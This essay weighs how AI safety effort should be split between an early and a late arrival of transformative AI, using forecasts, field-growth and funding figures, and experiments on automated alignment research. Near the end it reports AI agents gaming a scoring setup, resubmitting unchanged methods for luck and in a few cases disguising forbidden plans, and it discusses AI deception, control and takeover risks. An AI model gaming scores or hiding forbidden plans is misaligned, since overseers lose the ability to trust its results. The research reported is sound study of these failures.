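| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
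| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents were close on most of the benchmarks, but revenue was almost twice what they expected and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. A planner has to foresee the strength of companies and public opinion as well as test scores, so the errors in the table are a reason not to assume that public opinion in 2028 will be much as it is now. The survey also gives little help in choosing whose forecasts about 2035 to trust, because Epoch AI found that people who expected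 AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Other forecasters have done worse on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%, but AI scored 33%. The panel was also divided, with a quarter of its superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030. In earlier work, the institute found that domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. A planner relying on these median forecasts would have prepared for weaker AI than appeared.

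In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he got almost all of it right, although the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not appear. This shows that a person can foresee AI developments five years ahead. But the praise comes from one of his co-authors, and people noticed the forecast because it did well. A planner in 2021 would have had to pick him out from everyone else making predictions.

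The other forecast is an earlier model of AI timelines by Cotra. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing power were close, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she assumed. At 30%, algorithms become 1.3 times as good in a year, while at 200% they become 3 times as good, so her forecast of their progress is too low by a factor of about 2.3 after one year and about 65 after five. Cotra had said that she was least sure of this input, but a planner who used her result would still have had the wrong date.

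### Objections to relying on foresight

People find 2028 easy to picture because they imagine 2026 with better AI, but the detail can make the picture seem more certain than it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. This supports writing scenarios, but not building a plan around one of them. Confident forecasts can be wrong even about the near future. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. To make a project less dependent on one scenario, a planner can change one detail at a time, such as how far the leader is ahead of its rivals, and check whether the project would still help.

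Rapid change may also remove much of the early period's advantage in predictability. The AI Futures Project's view of the near future changed considerably within a year. After grading the predictions for 2025, it estimated that the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence might run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. Some of the difficulty was in assessing the present. Lifland and Kokotajlo's predictions of how much AI would speed up AI research were too high, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up that already existed in early 2025.

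Rapid progress could also make 2028 hard to foresee. If transformative AI means the same level of ability whenever it arrives, an arrival in 2028 requires as much progress from today's AI as an arrival in 2035, but in two years instead of nine. Automated researchers might replace current training methods within months, so a safety technique designed for today's models could be out of date even by 2028. The early period's advantage is therefore probably greatest for facts that depend on the calendar, such as who is president, and smaller for how the most advanced AI will work or how the public will react to it.

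Some work needs little foresight. Ord argued in 2014 that money, political influence, supporters and earning potential are less vulnerable to poor foresight, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He recommended building these resources first and doing most of the specific research later, with some exceptions for early research that helps a field grow. Compared with the plan in the earlier example, which had five conditions, building general resources depends on only one or two.

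Building up savings, influence or skills for a later period still takes some foresight. Savings are useful in 2035 only if money can still buy something that helps, and influence with one political party is worth less if another is in power. Training in a single current technique could lose most of its value if methods change, whereas the ability to design experiments or run an organisation should last longer, unless AI has taken over that work too. A planner who thinks 2035 is more likely than 2028 can save money and learn broadly useful skills now, then choose a specific problem when it is easier to see which one matters.

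## Whether other people will attend to a period

A planner who foresees exactly what a period will need may still add little if somebody else would have supplied it anyway. If ten teams have already written plans for responding to the theft of an AI model, an eleventh plan is worth much less than the first. A period's neglectedness is how little relevant work it will have received by the time it matters, counting both past and future work. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model expresses the comparison as a ratio of resources.

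How much people discuss a period today is a poor guide to how much attention it will eventually get. In late 2026, people who work on AI risk talk a great deal about 2027 and 2028 and very little about 2045, but people now at primary school can still contribute to work on 2045.

The count also depends on the problem. Forethought points out that researchers have analysed some plausibly important dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years. Somebody working on coups should count work on coups, and there is much less of that than work on making AI follow instructions.

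### Fewer years, and fewer people in each year

An early period gets less work than a late one because there are fewer years in which to do it and, if the field is growing, fewer people working in each of those years.

Suppose a field does one unit of work in the coming year, and transformative AI arrives after 2, 10 or 20 years. If the field never grows, it will have done 2, 10 or 20 units of work by then. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and thinks a similar pace is possible for another ten or twenty years. At 10% growth, the field does 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 units in the first two years. Apart from the growth rates, the figures in the table are invented for illustration. The last two columns assume logarithmic returns, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total.

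| Annual growth | Total after 2 years | Total after 10 years | Total after 20 years | Value of one more unit for the 2-year arrival, compared with the 10-year arrival | Compared with the 20-year arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 2.1 | 16 | 57 | 7.6 times | 27 times |
| 25% | 2.25 | 33 | 343 | 15 times | 152 times |

Based on the number of years alone, work for an early arrival is five times as valuable as work for an arrival in ten years. Growth of 25% a year triples that advantage. For an arrival in twenty years, growth matters more than the number of years, because it raises the advantage from tenfold to about 150-fold.

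These ratios are too large for a field that already has a history. If the field has always grown at the same rate, its past work adds up to 10 units at 10% growth and 4 units at 25%. That work counts towards all three totals, so it makes them more alike. At 10% growth, early work is 2.1 times as valuable as work for the ten-year arrival and 5.6 times as valuable as work for the twenty-year one. At 25%, the ratios are 6 and 56. A planner working on a new problem with almost no past work should use ratios closer to those in the table.

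The example also treats all the work as relevant, and much of it won't be. If only a fifth of the ten-year total turns out to be relevant, it falls from 33 units to fewer than 7, and the early period's advantage in the table falls from 15 times to 3. Poor foresight therefore leaves a distant period less crowded than you would expect from the number of people working on it, which partly offsets the harm poor foresight does to the planner's own work.

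### How fast the field is growing

The growth rates in the example describe a movement that works on many causes, of which AI is only one. A rough count in 2025 found about 1,100 people working full-time at AI safety organisations, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. A similar count in 2022 found about 400, so the total rose by about 40% a year, although some of the rise is probably due to better counting. The best-fit curve for the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

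Growth of 21% a year would give the field about 7,400 people by 2035, and 40% would give it about 32,000. If past work counts in full, early work would be 4.6 times as valuable as work for the ten-year arrival at the lower rate and 15 times as valuable at the higher one. The range is wide because the difference in growth compounds over eight years.

The head count could easily be far off. It covers organisations that call their work AI safety, so it misses academics who do similar research under another name. One university centre reported about 18 technical staff where the count had 10. Somebody at another institute thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions. Staff at AI companies are particularly hard to count, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone there who concentrates on safety might fit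 on a single transatlantic flight.

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The table shows how much the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.

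| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
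| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The sums are approximate because many of the figures are estimates and some money is counted twice when it passes through two funders. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large ones, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Without that figure, the expected total for 2026 is still 2.8 times the total for 2025.

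That pace can't last. If spending more than tripled every year until 2035, the field would be spending about $80 trillion a year by then. Spending growth is also a poor measure of how fast the work is growing. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking says that the organisation encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money for computing power and higher salaries. More computing power may speed up research, but a higher salary for someone already doing the job adds no work unless that person would otherwise have left.

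A shortage of grantmakers can also delay spending. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving from May 2026, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but rely on very few people to find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year. If the organisation makes one fewer hire, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

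One reader doubted this, because he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The reply was that such organisations might be waiting for a grantmaker to look at them again, or might offer a lower return than Coefficient Giving requires. The second reason has nothing to do with a shortage of staff, but both delay the work that the money could fund, and a one-year delay matters far more for a period that ends in 2028 than for one that ends in 2045.

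### How the effort divides between periods

All these figures cover the whole field. Nobody seems to have counted how much of the effort goes to each period, which a planner would also want to know. Delaney said in 2026 that it would be interesting to analyse how the safety community divides its effort between timelines.

The closest thing to an answer is a guess about how the field divides its attention between periods. Multiplier weights future years by the importance of the decisions people will make in them and by the leverage of work on those decisions. This gives 44% of the weight to the years before 2029, 24% to 2029–2032, 19% to 2033–2036 and 13% to everything later. Multiplier then suggests that the field's actual distribution may not be especially far from these shares. Nobody has checked this guess, and the leverage figures come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different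 question.

Counting how much work is aimed at each period would be difficult because funders sort their grants by subject. Coefficient Giving set up a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, but its other AI teams each cover a theme and fund work for a range of possible arrival dates. Much of their work also serves more than one period. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research group, runs for two years, so most of the results should arrive in time for 2029, but a method for controlling an untrustworthy AI might still be useful in 2035. A funder could estimate how its grants divide between periods by asking how much of each grant's value would be lost if transformative AI arrived before 2029.

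Even a perfect count of this year's effort would be a poor guide to how neglected a period is. In the example with 25% growth, suppose everybody works only on the early period for the next two years. The early period gets 2.25 units. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the ten-year arrival gets 31 units from the following eight years, nearly fourteen times as much. The field could therefore focus heavily on 2028 now and still end up doing much less work on it than on 2036.

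### What the attention of 2026 adds

The claim that the early period is neglected was easier to defend in 2023, when few people outside the field took an early arrival seriously. In 2026, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, AI companies and the White House reached an accord, the EU gained new powers over general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks), and AI companies paused some of their own work. Whether these developments make the early period less neglected depends on how much useful work they lead people to finish before it ends.

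A letter produces safety work only if its readers do something they would not otherwise have done. Likewise, an accord adds work only if the companies change what they do, for example by assigning more staff to test their models or letting outsiders check them. The EU's powers are more likely to produce work soon, because officials can use them on models that already exist. But the officials need people who can understand what the companies send them, and the European AI Office had only about 50 in the 2025 count.

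A pause works differently, since it gives people more time to do the work they were already doing. If the whole industry stopped for a month in the second year of the example with 25% growth, the early period would gain about 0.1 units of work, or 5% of its total. A pause by one company adds less work, because its rivals carry on. The gain is larger if, during the pause, the company moves its researchers from building AI to making it safe.

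Funding commitments are easier to assess than declarations. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years to British safety and security research. If the company supplies it evenly, only about $110 million worth will have arrived by the end of 2028, while researchers preparing for 2035 can use all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In the United States, DARPA and NSF offer universities about $1.5 million per project, but abstracts for the latest round were not due until 6 November, so results are very unlikely to appear before late 2027.

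One offer suits an early arrival much better. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for the first AI companies to let one another inspect their security, under independent supervision, before they release a model. An inspection could happen within months, but only if rival companies agree to it.

The events of 2026 have probably made the early period less neglected than it was a year ago, so an extra unit of work aimed at it is worth less. But they have not obviously made it less neglected compared with the late period. If the new effort triples the work done in every year from now on, it triples what both periods will receive, and the ratio between them stays the same apart from the effect of past work. If the effort takes two years to build up, nearly all of it benefits the late period. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and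 plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years.

### A surge of effort just before arrival

The growth example assumes that work increases smoothly. But people may pay little attention until AI is visibly about to transform society and then all rush to help, even if that happens in the early period.

Suppose that a final surge adds 50 units of work, whatever the arrival date. With 25% growth and no past work, the totals become about 52 units for the two-year arrival and 83 for the ten-year one. Work aimed at the two-year arrival is then only 1.6 times as valuable as work aimed at the ten-year one, compared with 15 times without the surge. A planner who expects a surge this large has little reason to prefer the early period for being more neglected.

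The money for such a surge may well exist. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year on all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would equal everything the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Funders can also act quickly. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. Recruiting the mathematicians and getting useful results from their work will take much longer.

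A surge in resources would probably do less for the early period. Forethought expects that if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, the safety community will be fairly rich but unable to spend most of its money well in the time left. AI workers might remove this delay, since a funder could put thousands of them on a problem as soon as one could do the job. But Forethought also expects progress after automation to be faster if automation comes early, which leaves less time to use AI workers before far more capable systems arrive. A surge that adds 50 useful units for a late arrival might add only five for an early one, and work for the early arrival would then be more than eleven times as valuable as work for the ten-year arrival.

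### A slump in attention

Effort could also shrink. If 2028 passes uneventfully, journalists and politicians may decide the warnings were wrong. An AI slump would also reduce the wealth of donors who hold shares in AI companies, so attention and money could fall at the same time. Forethought acknowledges that the movement could fade or lose its resources, and suggests using a lower growth rate to account for this.

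The field depends heavily on a few funders' decisions. Coefficient Giving is expected to provide 54% of the field's funding in 2026, and most of its own money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Some smaller funders have proved unreliable. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5–6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Another foundation announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had.

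But a slump doesn't undo work already done. In the example with 25% growth and 4 units of past work, suppose that effort falls to half a unit a year after the second year and stays there. AI arriving in two years would then be preceded by 6.25 units of work, and AI arriving in ten years by 10.25, so work aimed at the earlier arrival is still 1.6 times as valuable. The order reverses only if the older work also loses most of its use. If just a tenth of the 6.25 units is still relevant after ten years, the later period has about 4.6 units and becomes the more neglected of the two. This could happen if a new kind of AI replaced today's and the people who understood the old problems moved to other jobs. Both would have to happen, but a long slump makes each more likely.

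### When company makes work more valuable

Logarithmic returns imply that each extra person makes the next one less useful. That is roughly true of people who do the same job, but people who do different jobs can make one another more useful. A new grantmaker who distributes $30 million in a year gives out more than three times what the whole field spent in 2017, when the same person would have had almost nothing to distribute.

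Late periods may therefore offer opportunities that early ones lack. Forethought expects more opportunities to spend large sums well if transformative AI takes longer, because people will have had time to found organisations, train researchers and start very large projects. It also expects fewer *great* opportunities to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, since governments and other funders will already have taken many of them. Both seem likely, but more opportunities to spend money don't help a researcher whose best idea someone else has already published.

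A planner should count the people who will do the same work as them separately from those who will make that work more useful. Research fellowships expected to produce at least 2,000 graduates in 2026, while organisations were struggling to find senior researchers to supervise them. Another junior researcher would mostly be competing with those graduates, and still would be in 2030, but somebody who can supervise six of them has reason to expect to achieve more in any period that begins after the graduates have been hired.

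## When work on a later period can wait

People who prepare for 2028 first can still turn to 2035 if 2028 passes without a crisis, but those who start with 2035 can't prepare for 2028 once it has passed. How strongly this favours work on the earlier period depends on how much labour will be available later and how well it can make up for work not done in 2026.

An example from 2023 illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose that only 500 people will ever work on AI risk, and that transformative AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal probability. To give each date 5,000 person-years of work, all 500 people have to spend the ten years before 2033 preparing for the earlier date. If 2033 passes without transformative AI, they will all spend the following decade preparing for 2043. Splitting the first decade evenly would therefore give the earlier date 2,500 person-years and the later one 7,500.

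If returns are logarithmic, switching from an even split to full concentration on 2033 adds one doubling to the work done for 2033 and removes about 0.6 of a doubling from the work done for 2043. Since the two dates are equally likely, the gain outweighs the loss.

The answer depends on the length of the second interval. If the later date were 2038, the years after 2033 would supply only 2,500 person-years, and the planner should spend a quarter of the first decade's work on the later date. If it were 2053, the later date would get 10,000 person-years even if nobody worked on it before 2033, which is more than any plan could give the earlier date. Growth in the workforce has the same effect as a longer second interval.

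### A rule for dividing present work

The general rule below is a new derivation, not a published result. Suppose a field can do *A* units of work before the early period ends and *B* units afterwards. It aims a share *x* of the first *A* units at the early period and the rest at the late period. The early period has probability *p* of being the real one, and the late period has probability 1 − *p*. The real period will have had *xA* units of work if it is the early one, and (1 − *x*)*A* + *B* if it is the late one.

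Assume logarithmic returns, equal foresight, and that a doubling of work does as much good in one period as in the other. One more unit is then worth *p* / (*xA*) in the early period and (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *x*)*A* + *B*) in the late one. The field cannot improve its division once these two values are equal, which happens when

*x* = *p*(1 + *B*/*A*)

If the result is more than 1, all present work should go to the early period. The early period should get a share of all present and future work equal to its probability, but only present work can contribute to it.

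| Labour available later | Share of present work for the early period if *p* = 10% | If *p* = 20% | If *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| As much as now | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Four times as much | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Fourteen times as much | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The example of the 500 people is in the second row, in the 50% column. The last row roughly matches the earlier example of a field that grows by 25% a year and faces an arrival after either two years or ten. There, any probability above about 7% for the early period is enough for all present work to go to that period.

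A 7% chance is a weak reason to ignore the other 93%, and the rule gives this answer partly because it assumes that no work has yet been done for either period. If the field has already done *W* units of work that serve both periods equally well, the early period's share of present work changes by (2*p* − 1)*W*/*A*, which is a reduction whenever the early period is the less likely one. Such a field would have done four units of work already, so the early period would need a probability of about 15% to receive all present work. At 10%, it should receive only about 6%, because past work has already given it nearly its full share.

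Later labour may also be less effective than present labour. If an hour in 2033 does *d* times as much for the late period as an hour now, the planner should multiply *B* by *d*. With *p* = 20% and four times as much labour later, lowering *d* from 1 to ¼ reduces the early period's share from 100% to 40%. But *d* can also be greater than one. Planners foresee near needs better than distant ones, so a researcher in 2033 may do several times as much for 2035 as somebody guessing at its needs today, in which case it is better to wait.

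*B* should include only work that people will actually do for the late period. Suppose that in 2028 planners again see a fair chance of transformative AI within two years and assign everybody to the near date, and that their successors do the same in 2030 and 2032. Each group can point to plenty of labour still to come, but by 2035 the only work done that helps with that period will be what carries over from the earlier efforts. A planner who expects this should count only the hours that later people will probably spend on the late period, not all the hours they could spend.

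The rule does not yet account for early-period work that also helps in the late period. If a fraction *t* of early-period work carries over, each unit spent on the early period takes only 1 − *t* units away from the late period, so the planner should divide the early period's share by 1 − *t*. With *p* = 20% and as much labour later as now, a *t* of one half raises that share from 40% to 80%. Such carry-over seems common, for example in work on methods for supervising AI systems and on rules for the companies that build them.

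Late-period work seems to help the early period less than the reverse, since projects that need a decade to produce results do almost nothing for 2028. If a fraction *s* of late-period work does help the early period, the planner should subtract (1 − *p*)*s*/(1 − *s*) from the share. In the example with a share of 80%, *s* = 0.2 lowers it to 60%. If half the value transfers both ways, the share falls to zero, because each unit of work aimed at the likelier late period already gives the early period half a unit. Nobody seems to have measured *t* or *s* for any kind of work, so a planner has to guess them for each project.

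### Work that loses value if it waits

Using a single *d* for a whole field would hide the differences between tasks that matter most here. In 2014, Ord weighed nearsightedness against four reasons to work early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. Each applies to work for which later labour is a poor substitute.

Serial depth is the number of stages that people must complete one after another. Ord compares it to a skyscraper, where nobody can build the tenth storey before the ninth. Suppose a line of theory needs six stages of 18 months each. It takes nine years however many people join, so it has to start in 2026 to be ready for 2035. A start in 2028 leaves time for only four complete stages. Serial depth gives no reason to start before the last possible date, but extra money and staff can't make up for starting after it.

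Serial depth was also the reason for starting early that Ord trusted least. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how to weigh the benefit of an early start against the danger of starting on the wrong problem. If two years is right, most research for 2035 could wait until 2033. Research that needs new concepts may well take longer than a business project, but anyone who uses serial depth to justify starting now should be able to list the stages that must be done in sequence.

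Growth is a stronger reason because its effects compound. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He expected to have 25 to 35 years, which is long enough for a group growing at 25% a year to grow a hundredfold, since that takes about 21 years. In the nine years from 2026 to 2035, the same group would grow only about sevenfold. Even so, if a field growing at this rate stops recruiting for two years and then resumes, it will have 36% fewer people in every later year than it would have had. The loss is smaller if growth would soon have levelled off anyway, as Ord expects once a movement has reached the people who are naturally interested. He also warns that a movement can grow too fast, lose its values or collapse.

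Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree or better management. Somebody who learns to run a research team in 2027 can use the skill for eight years before 2035, compared with two years for somebody who learns in 2033. Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several. Each year of delay adds more specialists who will have to retrain.

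He thought it quite plausible that labour spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value if people did it early. His estimate for research on specific risks was that early work is worth a tenth as much as later work. Both factors would be less extreme over nine years, but the first would still be a reason to start early and the second a reason to wait, so "work for 2035" is too broad to defer or start as a whole.

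Institutions add delays that have little to do with research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), points out that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligent AI might not speed them up much. Leaders of governments and companies also usually stay in their posts for years, so anyone who wants more responsible leaders during a period of very rapid AI progress has to act before the election or appointment that selects them, which may come well before that period.

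Some decisions can no longer be influenced after a certain point. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and in 2025 Forethought expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for some of them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. This could happen years before AI transforms anything else, so an opportunity can end during the early period even if transformative AI arrives in the late one.

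Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it. They could therefore agree in advance to share, but once one of them has the technology, it no longer has a reason to sign.

For a task like this, *d* is zero, so the rule reduces to the first row of the table. If the chance of the early period is 20%, then 80% of present effort on such tasks should go to the late period, even if a far larger workforce is coming.

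### Leaving the work to AI

Much of the later workforce may be AI. If thousands of AI researchers will be available in 2033, *B* is far larger than *A*, and people should put off whatever those researchers will do well. Forethought gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster, searching for them by hand today helps patients only until that AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed what the earlier search produced. Nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences will probably also come late, so most preparation for them can wait, although a few people should build up expertise.

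Forethought argues that some problems other than alignment cannot be left for aligned superintelligence to solve, because they arrive before the AI that could manage them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, since that group would control it. Preparing now, by collecting good data or framing clear questions, may also let AI start on a problem a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal if progress is very fast.

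Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research which would take people decades to finish can be worth doing even if AI takes off soon, because AI researchers could pick up the unfinished work. The further people have clarified a line of research, the better they can direct AI along it, and the less they have to rely on the AI's own judgement. He has in mind theoretical fields such as decision theory and agent foundations (the study of what makes something an agent with goals). In terms of the rule, he claims that *s* is above zero for work that looks useful only in the late period.

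Work left for future AI will get done only if someone assigns AI to it. In reply to Vladimir_Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic said that AI company leaders are unlikely to give any of their AI labour to a research direction they don't respect, so researchers should worry about credibility and put off projects that are mostly engineering. Another commenter, johnswentworth, thought company leaders hardly mattered, because outsiders could run the latest public models themselves. Thane Ruthenis doubted that companies would keep selling their best models once those models became too dangerous or too profitable to share.

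Later evidence gives the doubters some support. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents as researchers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but they could not use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Anyone planning to leave work to AI in 2030 should therefore ask who will have access to it, as well as how good it will be.

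Charbel-Raphaël, also replying to Vladimir_Nesov, accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make such research ten times less useful. The time could go to safety work on existing systems, the research could seed a bad idea that AI then entrenches, and theorists have an obvious motive for believing the argument. These are good reasons for a discount. If the factor of ten is right, *s* is about 0.1, which lowers the early period's share only from 40% to 31%, given *p* = 20% and equal labour later.

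### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and came out very differently.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the kind of task that should be easiest to delegate to them. They chose ten failures that other researchers had already learned to measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the bad behaviour out of a small model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, was scored on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. Another AI checked the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model.

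For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for proposals on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers got $150.

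In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues report that AI agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six people's proposals closed 20% on average. These figures overstate the agents' advantage, because the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human one. That method was also chosen from about 150 attempts, whereas the people could not test or revise their proposals. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that people should build the benchmarks, let AI search for promising methods, and then refine those methods.

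Another test is closer to leaving alignment to AI, where a weaker model would have to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its safety training. Sonnet 5's work closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. But the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it doesn't show whether the model had others.

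Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a task with no score to improve. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

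The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had thought they could not do. But they lacked judgement about the research. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults.

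The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They think stronger models might do better and plan to test some. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) adds weaker evidence in the same direction. In that study, a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty, but nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions.

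The experiments are compatible, and together they suggest that, for now, AI can take over the search for a method once somebody has decided what to measure, but is much less reliable at deciding what to measure or when to abandon an idea. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) makes a similar division. Cotton-Barratt thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI, but he groups benchmark design with conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments now usually design the benchmarks too.

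The agents' dependence on earlier human work gives Vladimir_Nesov's argument some support. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposed methods built on one published technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although the researchers ran each version only once. Giving an agent a specific human idea to start from made no difference, perhaps because the published literature already contained enough ideas about these well-studied failures. An extra piece of human research could help AI more in a field with few papers, where there are fewer ideas to build on.

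Quantity might make up for poor judgement. *Alignment is not solved*, from the blog of Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, suggests letting AI try many ideas and filtering the results. It adds that automating the engineering alone would allow human researchers to get far more done, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw. Trying many ideas, however, requires a filter that works. Their AI reviewers gave some encouraging evidence, as they never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of self-review and found many of the faults that the human experts found. But both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

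A weak filter is more dangerous in alignment than in most research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about tasks that lack a clear standard of success and that humans systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much a set of tests reveals about a future model. Training on human approval teaches AI to produce answers that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same errors, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment a company might first discover its mistake by releasing a dangerous system, even if the AIs doing the research never meant to deceive anyone.

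Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by AI agents. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck, but a few agents disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers expect future AI to be harder to catch if its training rewards high scores more strongly. They also expect difficult failures to show up only after an AI system has worked for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, so alignment could fall behind even with plenty of AI researchers.

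The easier kind of automation can help with the harder problem. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, by Joe Carlsmith, proposes that automated researchers run large numbers of experiments on how people evaluate AI's work, so that people learn which conclusions they can trust before they delegate more. This requires an interval in which AI is useful but still under control. Someone planning for 2035 can reasonably hope that this interval will last several years. In 2028 it might last a few months, so leaving work to AI is riskier for the earlier period.

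### Telling deferral from neglect

Anyone who postpones work on a later period should be able to say who will do it, when they will start, and what will be lost by then.

Plans to leave work for later are often too vague about who will do it. "The safety community" or "AI" cannot be held to a promise. OpenAI's Superalignment team announced in 2023 that it would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the team later collapsed. Anyone who had left the problem to that team would have needed to notice the collapse and reconsider. AI workers also need an owner who will pay for their computing time and someone competent to check the results.

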